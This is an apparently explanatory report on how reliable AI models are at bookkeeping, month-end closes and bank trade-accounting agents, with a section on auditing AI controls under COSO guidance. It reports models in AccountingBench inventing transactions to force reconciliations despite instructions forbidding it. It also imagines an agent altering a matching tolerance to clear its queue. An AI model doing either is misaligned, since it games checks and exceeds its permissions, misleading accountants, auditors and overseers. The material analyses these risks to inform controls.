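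Each model closed one month at a time. Members of the Penrose team explained the details in a Hacker News discussion, copied on frontpage. The ledger already held the company's list of accounts and eight months of past transactions, so a model could see how the company had treated similar items. It could also search the data and write programs. The team cleared the model's working memory every month, but the model could look up its earlier decisions and continued with the ledger as it had left it. To finish a month, it had to reconcile the ledger with outside records such as bank statements and account for any difference.

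After the first month, the strongest models were typically within 1% of the accountant's balances. Over later months, the gap grew to more than 15%, or about half a million dollars. Lee adds in *AI In Accounting* that some models could not close even one month.

The team ran each experiment three times and charted only the run with the best final accuracy, which makes the models look better. But Penrose sells accounting software, so it benefits if general-purpose models look inadequate. One team member also expected that a more rigid set of tools and instructions would raise the scores.

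The team attributes the decline to errors that carried over from month to month. The first month began with clean balances, but in a later month a model might find an opening bank balance more than $100,000 away from the one on the bank's statement. It would then ignore the difference, or process the new transactions without removing duplicates, which made the next month's opening balances even less accurate. The growing amount of text the models had to process does not fully explain the decline, because the team cleared their memory each month.

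The models also struggled with accrual accounting, which records income when a company earns it and costs when the company incurs them, regardless of when cash changes hands. Lee reports that the models tended to revert to recording cash as it came in and went out.

### Forced reconciliations

Models often passed the monthly checks even when their books were wrong. According to Penrose's report, quoted on frontpage, they invented transactions or pulled in unrelated ones until the numbers added up. In one log, a model struggling with plus and minus signs wrote, "Let me just find a historical transaction that would make up the difference." This is a forced reconciliation, an entry with no supporting document, made only to get two totals to agree. The team's instructions prohibited it. Stricter wording made it less frequent at first, but the models eventually ignored the new wording too.

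Penrose claimed that a human accountant would never behave this way. Commenters disagreed, and bookkeepers call the practice a "plug" entry. The unexplained $1,800 adjustment in the month-end example was one. An accountant who posts a plug at least knows she has not found the cause, and a colleague can ask her about it. In AccountingBench, the invented entry became part of the history the model used the following month.

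A more controlled experiment suggests that pressure to balance the books can make models worse at noticing bad records. In *FinBalance*, Tumpati, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) gave models bundles of invoices, bank statements and contracts from made-up businesses and asked for accounting entries and a balance sheet. In one version, ordinary software added up the model's entries and showed it where the totals differed from its balance sheet. The model could then revise its answer once. This raised the share of exactly correct balance sheets by 30 to 33 percentage points in three model families.

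But 23 of the 143 bundles in this version contained a deliberate contradiction, such as an invoice whose total did not match its lines. The right response was to report the contradiction and produce no balance sheet. After the feedback, the rate at which smaller models identified these contradictions fell by 13 to 52 percentage points, or three to twelve bundles. With so few cases, the size of the effect is very uncertain. A decline makes sense, because the feedback drew attention to the totals when the problem was in the documents.

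Letting a model retry until its books balance is a risky way to use a reconciliation. A company could have the software list every entry the model posted after a reconciliation first failed, and ask an accountant to find the supporting document for each one.

### Results with newer models

Developers have replaced the models that Penrose tested. *APEX-Accounting* (Benchek, Bennett and colleagues, July 2026) reports results for nine newer models. This test is not independent of the industry either. Mercor, which supplies expert work for training and testing AI, built it with Ramp, which sells finance software.

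Forty-two accounting experts wrote 160 tasks for ten simulated companies, with each simulation stopped at a month-end. A typical task required the model to find and read seven or eight files, then reconcile accounts, post entries, explain a variance or calculate an accrual. The experts broke each correct answer into criteria, about 14 per task. Another model marked the answers and agreed with the experts 97% of the time.

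The best model, Claude Fable 5, met 56.4% of the criteria on average. Results for whole tasks were much lower:

| Measure over eight attempts per task | Result |
|---|---|
| Tasks Muse Spark 1.1, the top model on this measure, got fully right at least once | 21.5% |
| Tasks the most consistent model got fully right every time | 2.6% |
| Tasks that no model ever got fully right | 58% |

The 21.5% figure is useful only to someone who can tell which of the eight attempts is correct, and an accountant who could easily do that might not need the model. The 2.6% figure represents about four of 160 tasks.

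These scores understate what the models can do with ordinary bookkeeping, because Mercor chose material on which three earlier models had scored poorly. The models also could not ask colleagues questions, as accountants routinely do. At least one model earned partial credit on more than 95% of the tasks, according to Mercor's *Introducing new APEX-Accounting benchmark, built with Ramp*.

One of the published practice tasks shows that partial credit can mean little. Muse Spark 1.1 met 11 of the 24 criteria but missed an accounting error. When a law firm pays costs for a client's case and expects to recover them, it should record them as an asset. The model had to reconcile the ledger for these advances with the firm's main accounts. Both showed $0.00, so the model reported that they matched. But the firm had wrongly recorded $23,500 of lawyers' fees as an expense, which kept the amount out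 of both records. The model had retrieved the bills but never opened the document showing that the firm could recover the fees.

The model failed here because it missed a document, but the best models more often failed through errors of judgment. Benchek and colleagues classified 74 failures by the three best models and attributed most to faulty reasoning. In one case, Claude Fable 5 treated a programme director's report as a donor's written permission and released $15,000 of restricted money. Better surrounding software, modelled on Ramp's own system, raised the average score by only 1.2 points, which casts some doubt on the Penrose team's expectation that more rigid tools would solve much of the problem.

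FinBalance, a study by university researchers, also found frequent errors, although it did not test the strongest models of 2026. The best of its six models produced an exactly correct balance sheet 46% of the time. DeepSeek Chat did so 6.7% of the time, but when Tumpati and colleagues used ordinary software to add up its entries, 47.3% of the balance sheets were correct. A company should leave the addition to conventional software, but that would not correct the entries' citations to source documents. In one set of tests, 52% of the entries with the right accounts and amount cited the wrong documents, so a reviewer who followed the citation would often open the wrong invoice.

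Models score better on short tasks. Accounting Today's *Generalist AI gets a C+ in accounting* reports that DualEntry, another accounting software company, tested models on 101 workflows, such as classifying a transaction or reconciling a bank account. In a later round, the best model missed about one task in six, according to DualEntry's *Elon Musk's Grok Beat ChatGPT & Claude at Accounting (2026)*. If a month-end job had ten such tasks and the errors were independent, the model would get all ten right (5/6)¹⁰, or about 16%, of the time.

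APEX-Accounting and FinBalance show that models in mid-2026 could perform many of the steps in a close but could not reliably complete the work without review. Both test one period at a time, so they do not show whether newer models would still let errors accumulate over a year.

### One expense in the wrong account for a year

In AccountingBench, Claude recorded a web-hosting bill as a software subscription. For a company that delivers its product online, hosting is part of the cost of providing the service, while a subscription to a design tool is overhead. A commenter on Hacker News thought it unfair to expect a model to know this. The team replied that the ledger contained earlier hosting bills in the right account, and that models followed such examples often but not always.

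Suppose a company pays $4,000 a month for hosting, and in January a model puts the bill under software subscriptions. The entry adds $4,000 to the subscriptions account and takes $4,000 from the bank account. Its two sides are equal, and the bank statement shows the same payment. In February, the model looks up how the company treated this supplier last time and repeats the mistake. By December, the accounts look like this:

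| | Correct | Recorded |
|---|---|---|
| Sales | $600,000 | $600,000 |
| Cost of providing the service | $240,000 | $192,000 |
| Gross profit | $360,000 | $408,000 |
| Overheads | $300,000 | $348,000 |
| Operating profit | $60,000 | $60,000 |

The ledger balances, the bank account reconciles and the operating profit is right, but the books show a gross margin of 68% when the true figure is 60%. A manager who relied on the higher figure might set prices too low, and a lender might underestimate the cost of expanding the business.

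Double-entry bookkeeping cannot catch this mistake, because it tests only whether the two sides of each entry are equal. A bank reconciliation tests whether the money moved, but not what it was for. If the model had recorded the hosting bills as equipment, the company would have reported a profit of $108,000 before depreciation, and both checks would still have passed. The error would also have carried into the next year's books, because a company carries its asset balances forward.

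Reviewers often look for changes from the previous month, and they would find none after January, so the eleven later entries would appear to confirm the first. To find the error, somebody has to open a hosting bill and decide where it belongs without using the earlier entries as a guide.

Misclassification is common enough for this to matter. Public Accountant reported in 2025 that Digits, a competitor in AI accounting, had tested 19 general-purpose models on 17,792 real transactions from more than 100 small businesses, and none classified more than 70% correctly. Digits reported a higher score for its own product, a result in which it has a commercial interest. Its method included blocking any account the client did not already use, which prevents some errors but would not have prevented the error above, since both accounts existed.

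An owner's check can have the same weakness. Moriarity (2026), in *Claude is my accountant now*, describes how Claude Opus 4.5 prepared a year's accounts for his small software business in about six minutes. He confirmed that the reported closing cash, $2,728.70, matched his bank and payment accounts, but this check could not detect misclassified payments because they would not change the cash balance.

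The figures themselves suggest a possible gap. Moriarity asked for accrual accounts. Claude reported a net income of $14,905.74 and payments of $14,000 to the two owners, and the business had started the year with $1,822.96:

1,822.96 + 14,905.74 − 14,000.00 = 2,728.70.

Profit therefore equals, to the cent, the year's cash flow before the owners' payments. The accounts contain no net adjustment for unpaid bills or for customers who had paid in advance. Perhaps none was needed, but cash accounting, the habit Lee described in AccountingBench, would give the same result. In a business with less than $20,000 of sales, the difference is probably small, and Moriarity was sending the reports to an accountant anyway.

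### Accountants who use generative AI

Jung Ho Choi of Stanford and Chloe Xie of MIT studied accountants who kept control of the work while supervising AI software that classifies transactions, records accruals and reconciles accounts. They partnered with a company that sells the software to accounting firms.

The study surveyed 277 accountants and examined records from 79 small and medium-sized firms, covering hundreds of thousands of transactions. According to the abstract reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *Early evidence on human + Ai in accounting* (2025), accountants who used AI supported 55% more clients a week and moved about 8.5% of their time away from routine data entry. In a 40-hour week, 8.5% is about three and a half hours. Public Accountant reports that firms closed the month 7.5 days sooner on average and that their ledgers became 12% more detailed.

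In *Generative AI in Financial Reporting*, Choi and Xie planned to estimate the software's effect by comparing firms that introduced it at different times. Suppose one firm starts in March and another in September. If closing times fall at the first firm in April but not at the second, a seasonal change that affects both firms cannot be the reason. The comparison also accounts for permanent differences between firms, such as one always having been slower.

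The study cannot rule out that the first firm changed something else in March. A new manager might have bought the software and also made clients send their receipts earlier, and the study would attribute the effects of both changes to the software. Choi and Xie acknowledged in a registration of their research that firms choose whether to use AI. They planned an experiment with about 300 accountants, some with AI and some without, partly to address this problem.

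The evidence on quality is weaker than the evidence on speed. PYMNTS's *Does Gen AI in Accounting Live up to the Hype?* says the data suggested that quality improved, but a faster close or a more detailed ledger is not necessarily more accurate. Splitting "office costs" into rent, repairs and supplies gives managers more information, but it also gives the software more chances to misclassify an entry. Comparing a sample of entries with their invoices would measure accuracy directly. Penrose's comparison with an accountant's balances was a rougher check.

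The benefits depended on experience. The software gave each classification a confidence score, and senior accountants tended to step in when the score was low. Stanford GSB reports that junior staff were more likely to accept an answer even when the software had flagged it as uncertain, and that they gained less from using AI. CFO Dive also quotes Choi and Xie on the opposite mistake, in which less experienced accountants make too little use of the software's suggestions. The experienced pathologists in the earlier experiment also relied less on AI, but the accounting study also shows that senior accountants were selective about where they intervened.

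Confidence scores help people decide where to look first, but checking only the low-confidence items can miss many errors. Suppose the software assigns 95% confidence to 900 transactions and 60% to another 100, and both figures are accurate. It will make about 45 errors in the first group and 40 in the second, so an accountant who checks only the second group will find at most 40 of the 85 errors. Those checks are a good use of her time, because about two in five of the items are wrong, compared with one in 20 of the rest. But a recurring mistake such as the hosting bill could easily be in the group she skips, because a model with several matching entries to copy may assign higher confidence to the wrong account.

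### Correction before errors carry forward

| | AccountingBench | Choi and Xie |
|---|---|---|
| Who closed the books | A model alone | Accountants using AI software |
| Companies | One | 79 |
| Main outcome | Balances drifted by more than 15% | Month-end close 7.5 days sooner |
| Who corrected errors during the year | Nobody except the model | The accountants |
| Main weakness | One company, with only the best of three runs charted | Firms chose whether to adopt AI |

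Both results can be right, because correcting an error in January also gives the model a correct example to copy in February. If an accountant moves the first hosting bill to the proper account, the company has a $4,000 error for only a few days. If nobody moves it and the model repeats the mistake every month, the company has a $48,000 error in December and twelve bad examples. AccountingBench began with eight months of the company's own history, and the models performed well at first. An accountant who corrects the books every month keeps the model in a similarly favourable position.

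This explanation is plausible, but neither study tested it. Choi and Xie's partner also supplied specialised software, which may have been more accurate than the general-purpose models. Their main results measure speed and workload, not how far the balances were from correct. A direct test would have the same model keep the same company's books twice, with an accountant correcting the entries each month in only one run.

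The explanation also assumes that the accountant looks at the entries. Some of the 7.5-day reduction may have come from skipping checks that used to find errors, and closing times alone cannot show whether this happened. Stanford GSB describes the study as early evidence that AI errors can pass through systems with human review.

Accountants may also find it harder to gain experience. One question MIT Sloan lists for future research is how organisations should prepare for accountants who have never worked without AI. If juniors learn which account a hosting bill belongs in by classifying hundreds of bills, a firm that automates this work will need another way to train the seniors whose interventions make the system safer.

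### Use in finance departments

Choi and Xie's survey is a poor guide to how many accountants use AI. Nine of the 277 respondents worked for the partner company and almost all the others used its software, according to the blog post *Some good news for human accountants in the face of generative AI* (2025). People who pay for accounting software from an AI company are likely to use AI more than accountants in general. CFO Dive reported that even in this group, 62% worried about errors and inaccuracy.

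"Use" also covers very different degrees of reliance. Moriarity wrote in January 2026 that his father, a certified public accountant, and most colleagues at his father's firm used language models mainly for research and drafting documents, and had not yet given them multi-step work. This is only one firm, but it shows why a survey of whether departments use AI is little evidence of who is closing the books. Public Accountant lists other limited uses, including extracting data from documents, suggesting accounts and matching transactions. An accountant can check each of these results separately before it affects the next month.

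Companies that promised to automate the whole job have a poor record, although much of it predates current models. Bench, a US bookkeeping service, raised $100 million, acquired nearly 40,000 customers and spent 13 years trying to automate the work before it suddenly closed its platform in December 2024. ScaleFactor had raised a similar amount and failed several years earlier. Public Accountant reports that Forbes alleged ScaleFactor had hired bookkeepers in the Philippines and passed their work off as AI. If so, its customers were relying on human bookkeepers without knowing it.

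## AI agents in trade accounting and settlement at banks

Trade accounting records what a bank has bought and sold and what it owes or is owed on those trades. A wrong amount can become a wrong payment the next day, whereas an accountant closing a company's books usually has days to correct an entry. Goldman Sachs, the US investment bank, has been working with Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, on AI agents for trade accounting. BNY, a large US custodian bank, already uses agents for narrower tasks.

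### Goldman's plans for Claude

Much of the work in trade accounting is reconciliation. In American Banker's *Goldman equips AI agents to do trade accounting, onboarding*, Indranil Bandyopadhyay of the research company Forrester explains that staff compare the bank's ledgers with other firms' confirmations and outside banks' statements. Marco Argenti, Goldman's chief information officer, described agents that read documents, extract details and decide whether to ask for another document. He was discussing both trade accounting and checks on new clients, but his detailed examples came from the client checks.

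Both tasks consist largely of following rules, and Argenti said fixed-rule software already does most of the work. Goldman needs a language model, in his account, because people still have to handle the exceptions. He said that if a bank processes hundreds of millions of transactions a day, even 1% outside the rules leaves thousands. The actual number would be higher, since 1% of 100 million is a million.

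A fixed rule can resolve an exception only if somebody foresaw it. Suppose a broker's confirmation shows €1,000 more than the bank expected to pay. The broker may have added commission or a tax, used a different exchange rate or typed the price wrongly, and the explanation may be in a scanned contract or an email. A programmer could write a rule for each cause, but every new broker, document layout and type of fee would need another one. A language model can read an unfamiliar document without a new rule. Argenti said that rules and language models together could get "really close to 100%". He seems to have meant the share of cases they can handle, and the share they get right could be lower.

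Bandyopadhyay stressed that Claude is not the system of record, the ledger that the bank treats as authoritative. The agent prepares work for the accounting system, and people concentrate on exceptions and final decisions. This arrangement protects the ledger only if a person or program can stop a bad proposal before it is posted. If the agent's corrections post automatically, any errors in them will enter the ledger too.

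Jonathan Pelosi, who heads Anthropic's financial services business, told American Banker that Claude reports uncertainty when data are ambiguous and cites its sources in every output. These are a vendor's claims about its own product. In the FinBalance tests, other models often cited the wrong documents.

Firms without engineering staff like Goldman's can start from ready-made templates. Anthropic's *Agents for financial services* includes one agent that reconciles general ledger accounts and another that prepares journal entries for the month-end close. IT Brief New Zealand reported that users remain responsible for reviewing and approving the output before anyone acts on it.

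### Whether Goldman's agents are in production

Accounts from early 2026 differ on how far Goldman had got with Claude. Citing an interview Argenti gave to CNBC, Observer's *Goldman Sachs' Information Chief Marco Argenti Deepens A.I. Push with Anthropic* (2026) reported on 6 February that the bank was using Claude primarily in accounting and compliance. American Banker wrote of "plans" to use it in trade accounting and client onboarding. AI News' *Goldman Sachs tests autonomous AI agents for process heavy work* reported that agents built on Claude Opus 4.6 had shortened reconciliation and document review in tests, but that Goldman had not released performance figures.

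Goldman Sachs' *2025 Annual Report*, published in March 2026, lists the first six areas that management wanted to reorganise around AI. They include client onboarding but not trade accounting. Argenti has said that software developers' efficiency rose by up to 20%, according to American Banker's *#3 Marco Argenti gives Goldman Sachs coders an AI helper*. That figure cannot be applied to accounting.

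The evidence indicates that Goldman had built and tested agents for trade accounting by early 2026, but it does not show that the agents now correct or post live trades.

Argenti also told American Banker that the same group of people could handle "five to ten times the cases". The effect on accuracy would depend on how the time is saved. Suppose an accountant resolves 20 exceptions in an eight-hour day, or one every 24 minutes. With five to ten times as many, she would have 2.4 to 4.8 minutes for each. That may be enough if the agent has found the right documents and she only needs to read them, but it is too little if she has to search for a contract the agent overlooked.

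### BNY's payment agents

There is stronger evidence that agents are in production at BNY. Forrester, which had worked with the bank for months, reports in *BNY Built Its Digital Workforce Backward* that BNY had more than 130 "digital employees" at work. A digital employee is a bundle of agents with its own login and email address, according to Axios' *This Wall Street bank has over 100 "digital employees"* (2025).

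One of BNY's AI agents repairs cross-border payments with incomplete addresses. The bank first tried software bots that followed a script through every screen, but its mix of old and new systems kept breaking the scripts, and staff spent much of their time maintaining the bots. Microsoft's *The making of a frontier firm* describes the replacement, an agent with a small task. It reads the address on a payment, uses a mapping service to work out whether "York" is in Britain, South Africa or Australia, checks the country code and sends the corrected payment to a person for review.

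Microsoft supplies technology to BNY, so its account is partly advertising. Microsoft reports that validations that used to take five or six minutes now take under 30 seconds, and that open payment investigations fell by nearly 80%. It does not say whether the 30 seconds include human review, and it gives no error rate. Investigations would fall if the agent resolved the problems, but also if wrong corrections went through and nobody had complained yet.

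Microsoft reports that reviewers at BNY sometimes sent back the agent's responses out of habit, although the responses were not wrong. The team addressed this through coaching and retraining. This may have been a sensible remedy for under-reliance, but it could also teach reviewers that sending responses back is a fault, so the bank would need to check afterwards that they still rejected wrong ones.

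BNY also places each agent, or "digital employee," within one team so that none has broad access to the bank's information, an executive told HR Grapevine (2025). Forrester reports that the bank logs every action along with the agent's rationale. The action log is more useful to an investigator than the rationale, because the rationale is generated text and can be wrong.

BNY also uses its internal AI platform, Eliza, to predict which trades might settle late so that staff can step in early, according to Cloud Wars. These predictions don't change any records. A wrong one wastes some staff time, which is less serious than a wrong correction that can send money to the wrong country.

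### Agents that call a fixed-rule engine

Duco, a UK company whose software reconciles financial data, divides work between fixed rules and language models in its product. The company says in a press release, *Duco Launches The First Agentic Operations Platform For Financial Services* (Mondo Visione, 2026), that agents use its matching, rules and audit functions rather than replace them. The agents reach these functions through the Model Context Protocol, a standard way for AI models to call other software. An agent can decide that two files need comparing, but the fixed-rule engine does the comparison.

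This design removes one kind of error, since a language model no longer has to decide whether two columns of numbers agree. But the agent can still give the engine the wrong instructions. If it sets the engine to ignore differences of up to €1,500 when the bank's policy is €10, the engine will correctly apply that tolerance and match a trade that is €1,000 out. Duco's claim of "provable accuracy" can therefore apply to the engine's calculations, but not to the instructions it receives. A bank could set the tolerances itself and give the agent no way to change them.

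Duco says ten firms were using its agents in production in May 2026, and that building a new reconciliation process took four hours instead of two days. By its account, the agent ran for about 20 minutes of the four hours and human review took the rest. The Paypers repeated the figures and attributed them to Duco. The large share of time spent on review is encouraging if it is typical. Review is worth more on a new process than on a single trade, because a mistake in the process would affect every item that later passes through it.

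DTCC, the group that clears and settles most US share trades, is at an earlier stage. Its chief information officer said in DTCC's *Navigating Transformation* (2026) that it had "begun" using AI agents and coding tools and already saw productivity gains. She gave no figures and did not say that agents settle trades. In early 2026, a Deutsche Bank team won $75,000 in a DTCC competition towards developing NovaMind, a set of agents for post-trade exceptions. The system was not in production.

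| Organisation | Use | Stage in 2026 | Result claimed | Who claims it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goldman Sachs | Trade accounting and client onboarding | Plans and tests | Five to ten times the cases | Goldman's chief information officer |
| BNY | Repairing payment details | In production | Under 30 seconds instead of five or six minutes | BNY staff, through Microsoft, a supplier |
| Duco's clients | Building reconciliations and other post-trade work | Ten firms in production | Four hours instead of two days | Duco, the vendor |
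| DTCC | Agents and coding tools | Early use | Productivity gains, without figures | DTCC |

All the figures in the table concern speed or capacity. Outsiders cannot learn from them how often an agent's corrections are wrong or how often reviewers notice the errors, and a bank needs to know both to decide how far to rely on the agent.

### One exception from extraction to posting

Suppose a bank buys 40,000 shares at €25 for a fund and expects to pay €1,000,000. The broker's confirmation lists €1,001,000. The bank's fixed-rule engine matches the security, the quantity and the date but rejects the amount, and the trade becomes an exception.

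The agent extracts the price, quantity, €1,000 commission and total from the confirmation. A program can check that each figure appears in the document and that 40,000 × €25 plus €1,000 equals €1,001,000, but it cannot easily check whether the broker has since emailed a newer version.

*Comparison with the ledger.* Ordinary software retrieves the ledger entry and finds a difference of €1,000. Bandyopadhyay argued that a program can validate a settlement amount against the ledger, which is an advantage over tasks with no definite answer. But the check works well only where the two records ought to agree. Here the extracted amount fails the check because the agent read it correctly. If the agent had misread the total as €1,000,000, the amount would have passed the check and the exception would have gone undetected.

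The agent looks for a reason for the €1,000 difference and finds a fee agreement that allows the broker 0.1%, which is exactly that amount. It proposes adding the €1,000 to the cost of the shares and to the sum the bank will pay. But suppose the parties replaced that agreement last month with one that includes commission in the price. The fund then owes only €1,000,000, and the bank should ask the broker for a corrected confirmation. A program that checked only the arithmetic would approve the wrong correction, because the arithmetic is correct under the old agreement.

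*Approval.* A trade accountant opens the confirmation and the current fee agreement, ideally before reading the agent's explanation. She then approves the correction, changes it or sends it back. If she reads only the agent's summary, she will see a €1,000 difference and a contract that accounts for it exactly.

Conventional software posts the entry. It should reject the entry if the amount or account has changed since the approval, if the entry does not balance or if the accountant lacks authority for that amount. The engine then compares the records again and finds that they match. This second match proves little, because the bank has just changed its own figure to equal the broker's. COSO, the body behind a widely used internal control framework, gives automatic posting as an example in its guidance. With automatic posting, no person would review the proposed entry before it reached the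 ledger.

| Step | What a program can verify | What needs judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Extraction | The figures are in the document and add up | Whether this is the final confirmation |
| Comparison | The size of the difference | Whether both records describe the same trade, if their references differ |
| Proposed correction | 0.1% of €1,000,000 is €1,000, and the entry balances | Which fee agreement applies |
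| Approval | The accountant has authority and opened the documents | Whether the documents support the correction |
| Posting | The posted entry is identical to the approved one | Nothing further, if the approval was sound |

The bank could move some of the judgement into the program by keeping a list of fee agreements with their start and end dates, so that the program could reject expired ones. Somebody would have to keep the list up to date, and the next exception might concern a tax, which the list would not cover.

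### How many wrong corrections get through

Suppose a bank processes 1,000,000 settlement instructions and 1% of them become exceptions. The agent proposes a correction for each of these 10,000 and is wrong on 1%, or 100. If reviewers catch 70% of the agent's errors, the number of wrong corrections that survive is

1,000,000 × 0.01 × 0.01 × (1 − 0.70) = 30.

All four inputs are invented. The next table changes one at a time and leaves the others as they were.

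| Input | Lower value | Errors left | Higher value | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions (1,000,000) | 500,000 | 15 | 2,000,000 | 60 |
| Share that become exceptions (1%) | 0.5% | 15 | 3% | 90 |
| Agent's error rate (1%) | 0.1% | 3 | 5% | 150 |
| Share of errors that reviewers catch (70%) | 20% | 80 | 95% | 5 |

Reviewing the 10,000 exceptions at two minutes each takes about 333 hours, and reviewers catch one of the agent's errors for every 4.8 hours of work. If the agent is wrong on only 0.1% of the exceptions, reviewers catch one error for every 48 hours of work, and skipping review would leave only ten errors. The bank might then check a sample of the small, reversible corrections and review every correction that redirects a large payment.

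The calculation also leaves out two sources of error, each of which could easily add more than 30 errors. Reviewers see 9,900 correct proposals, and if they wrongly change 0.5% of them, they add about 50 errors. The engine has also matched 990,000 instructions that nobody reviews. If one in 10,000 of those matches is wrong, that adds another 99 errors, which an agent that works only on exceptions will never encounter. As with the low-scoring activity at Merrill Lynch, the bank would have to sample the matched items to estimate how many are wrong.

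### Tired people and repeated errors

Argenti answered the objection that software lacks a human instinct for fraud by saying that people make mistakes too. He told American Banker that people are easy to fool, and that someone who is alert in the morning may have "a moment of weakness" after lunch or late in a shift. He wanted people and AI to work together, with the AI detecting subtle signs that a person had overlooked.

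A bank should compare the agent's errors with those of its own staff. If people who resolve exceptions by hand are wrong 2% of the time and their reviewers also catch 70% of the errors, 60 wrong corrections survive, compared with 30 for the agent, so the bank would be safer with the agent. Few banks could make this comparison with real figures unless they had measured their staff's errors before introducing the agent, and none of the accounts of Goldman or BNY includes such a measurement.

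An average also doesn't show whether errors share a cause. Forty tired accountants make different mistakes on different trades, but an agent may make the same mistake on every confirmation from one broker, perhaps because the broker moved the commission to another column. Suppose all 100 wrong corrections have that cause, and reviewers have a 70% chance of noticing the pattern and a 30% chance of missing it entirely. The average is still 30 surviving errors, but on any particular day the bank has either none or 100. If all 100 concern one client or security, the total could be large enough to matter even if each correction is small.

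Once somebody has found one, an agent's repeated errors are easier to repair than many people's unrelated mistakes, which no single search would find. If the agent made the same error on one broker's confirmations, the bank can search for all of that broker's confirmations and reverse the agent's corrections together. To do so, the bank must have recorded which documents and which version of the model the agent used.

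An agent can also do something that nobody authorised. If its task is to clear exceptions and it has access to the matching tolerance, it might change the tolerance to empty its queue. A tired accountant may approve the wrong amount, but is unlikely to change the tolerance. Instructions are a weak safeguard, since the models in AccountingBench posted invented entries although their instructions prohibited them. The bank should instead give the agent only the permissions it needs. In the example above, it needs to read confirmations, fee agreements and ledger entries, and to write to a list of proposals. It does not need to post entries, release payments or edit the fee agreements.

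Banks also need to take care over who can build agents. More than one in three BNY employees has built one on Eliza, according to Forrester. PYMNTS's *Goldman Benches Its Vibe Coders While BNY Lets Everyone Build* (2026) reported in November that Goldman has restricted Claude Code and GitHub's coding tools largely to engineers and quantitative specialists. That restriction does not concern the accounting agents. Wider access lets the people who know the exceptions design the tools, but a clerk who builds an agent, runs it and approves its output combines duties that the bank had separated.

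In *From Where I Sit*, Argenti warned Goldman's former employees about the risks of unsupervised agents and about people's tendency to over-rely on model output optimised for plausibility. Tired reviewers are especially likely to over-rely on it, which weakens his argument from fatigue when the bank depends on those same reviewers as its safeguard.

### Less time to correct a mistake

Under a two-day settlement cycle, a Monday trade settled on Wednesday, so a bank that found an exception on Monday evening had all of Tuesday to call the broker, find the current fee agreement and wait for a new confirmation. Under a one-day cycle (T+1), the trade settles on Tuesday, so the bank has to do the same work on Monday evening or early Tuesday. If the broker is in another time zone, its office may be closed for most of that time.

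The 333 hours of review in the example would occupy about 42 people for an eight-hour day. If the review had to be finished in the two core business hours that the European industry expects under T+1, the bank would need 167 people. With only 42, reviewers would have about 30 seconds for each exception.

Vendors and market operators, including Duco and DTCC, present shrinking settlement windows as a reason to automate. DTCC's Val Wotton said that Europe's move to T+1 "demands automation". Vendors and operators are right that people could not prepare 10,000 corrections by hand in two hours, and an agent that prepares them in minutes leaves more of the window for review. But the deadline also tempts banks to shorten the review.

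A bank can decide in advance what to do with a correction that nobody has reviewed by the settlement deadline. Under the EU's penalty rates, a one-day delay on €1 million of liquid shares costs €100. In the commission example, a wrong correction would overpay the broker by €1,000. At an error rate of 1%, the expected loss is €10, so it is cheaper to settle on time and review the correction the next morning. If the agent has instead proposed a new destination account, an error puts the whole €1 million at risk. Even if the bank could recover the money after 98 of every 100 such errors, the expected loss at the same error rate would be €200 per proposal, twice the penalty. The bank should hold that payment until somebody has checked the account.

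These sums leave out the labour of resolving a failed trade and the further failures it can cause, so a bank would accept somewhat more risk than it would based on the penalty alone. The 1% may also be wrong for unusual cases, which are the most likely to be waiting at the deadline.

A short settlement window also makes the bank more dependent on its supplier. Bandyopadhyay warned that a workflow built around one provider is exposed to outages and changes in the model's behaviour, and recommended designs that let a bank switch models. If the agent stops working at six in the evening, a bank that settles the next day has little time to switch. The replacement may also misread documents that the first model handled well, so the bank would have to test it on past exceptions well in advance. The bank would also need enough staff who can still resolve the largest exceptions by hand.

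## COSO's guidance and the audit test for AI controls

A bank can decide how closely its staff review an agent's corrections, but if its shares trade in the United States, it may also have to satisfy an auditor that the review works. The same applies to any company listed there that lets a language model match invoices or post entries. Auditors often need very few tests of an automated control, but the reasons for this apply much better to fixed-rule software than to generative AI.

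### Control reports under Sarbanes-Oxley

Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002, after accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom. Under section 302, a listed company's chief executive and chief financial officer certify with each annual and quarterly report that they are responsible for the company's controls and that, as far as they know, the report contains no material misstatement. Section 404 requires management to report every year on whether internal control over financial reporting is effective. At larger companies, the auditor must also give an opinion on those controls.

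The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) oversees the auditors of listed companies and sets the standard for auditing internal controls, *AS 2201*. Under the standard, a company's controls are not effective if they have even one material weakness. A material weakness is a deficiency that leaves a reasonable possibility that the controls will fail to prevent, or detect in time, a material misstatement in the accounts. No misstatement needs to have occurred, so a company whose AI system posted every entry correctly for a year could still have a material weakness if nobody would have noticed a serious mistake.

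SEC rules require management to judge its controls against a recognised framework, and the auditor must use the same one. The most common choice comes from COSO, the Committee of Sponsoring Organizations of the Treadway Commission, a body formed in 1985 by five associations of accountants, auditors and finance executives. Its 2013 framework has 17 principles in five groups: the control environment, risk assessment, control activities, information and communication, and monitoring.

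### The status of the 2026 guidance

On 23 February 2026, COSO released guidance on applying this framework to generative AI. Three academics, a managing director at the audit firm EY and a finance director at Meta wrote it. The guidance, *Achieving Effective Internal Control Over Generative AI (GenAI)* (Emett, Eulerich and colleagues, 2026), keeps the 17 principles and applies them to eight uses of AI, such as extracting data, reconciling transactions and running multi-step workflows. It leaves out rule-based automation, which COSO had covered separately.

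The guidance is not a binding standard. KPMG's *COSO releases GenAI roadmap* (2026) explains that COSO develops its frameworks through a formal process, and that the new document is neither a framework nor an update to the 2013 one. Deloitte's *COSO Releases Publication on Internal Controls Related to Generative AI* (2026) also advises against treating it as a "prescriptive rulebook". Some of its wording sounds stricter, such as the "minimum control expectations" it offers for each use of AI. A company may still choose other controls, but should expect its auditor to ask why they are as good.

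### When a company relies on AI

Under Emett and colleagues' working definition, a company relies on AI when an AI system's output forms part of management's evidence that a financial reporting control is well designed or works in practice. They illustrate this with two ways of matching journal entries, the individual records in a company's ledger, to supporting documents.

In the first case, AI matches the entries automatically and management approves the posting after looking only at the AI's output, which is reliance. In the second case, AI suggests the matches, but the person responsible for the control redoes the matching for all or a sample of the items and then documents the review. Emett and colleagues class this as non-reliance.

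A person approves the entries in both examples, but whether management relies on the AI output depends on whether that person has evidence from outside the AI system. If management does rely on the output, the company should record the prompt, the settings and the model version. It should also explain how it chose any sample and resolved exceptions, and keep enough evidence for someone else to assess the control. If management does not rely on the output, the company may need less documentation.

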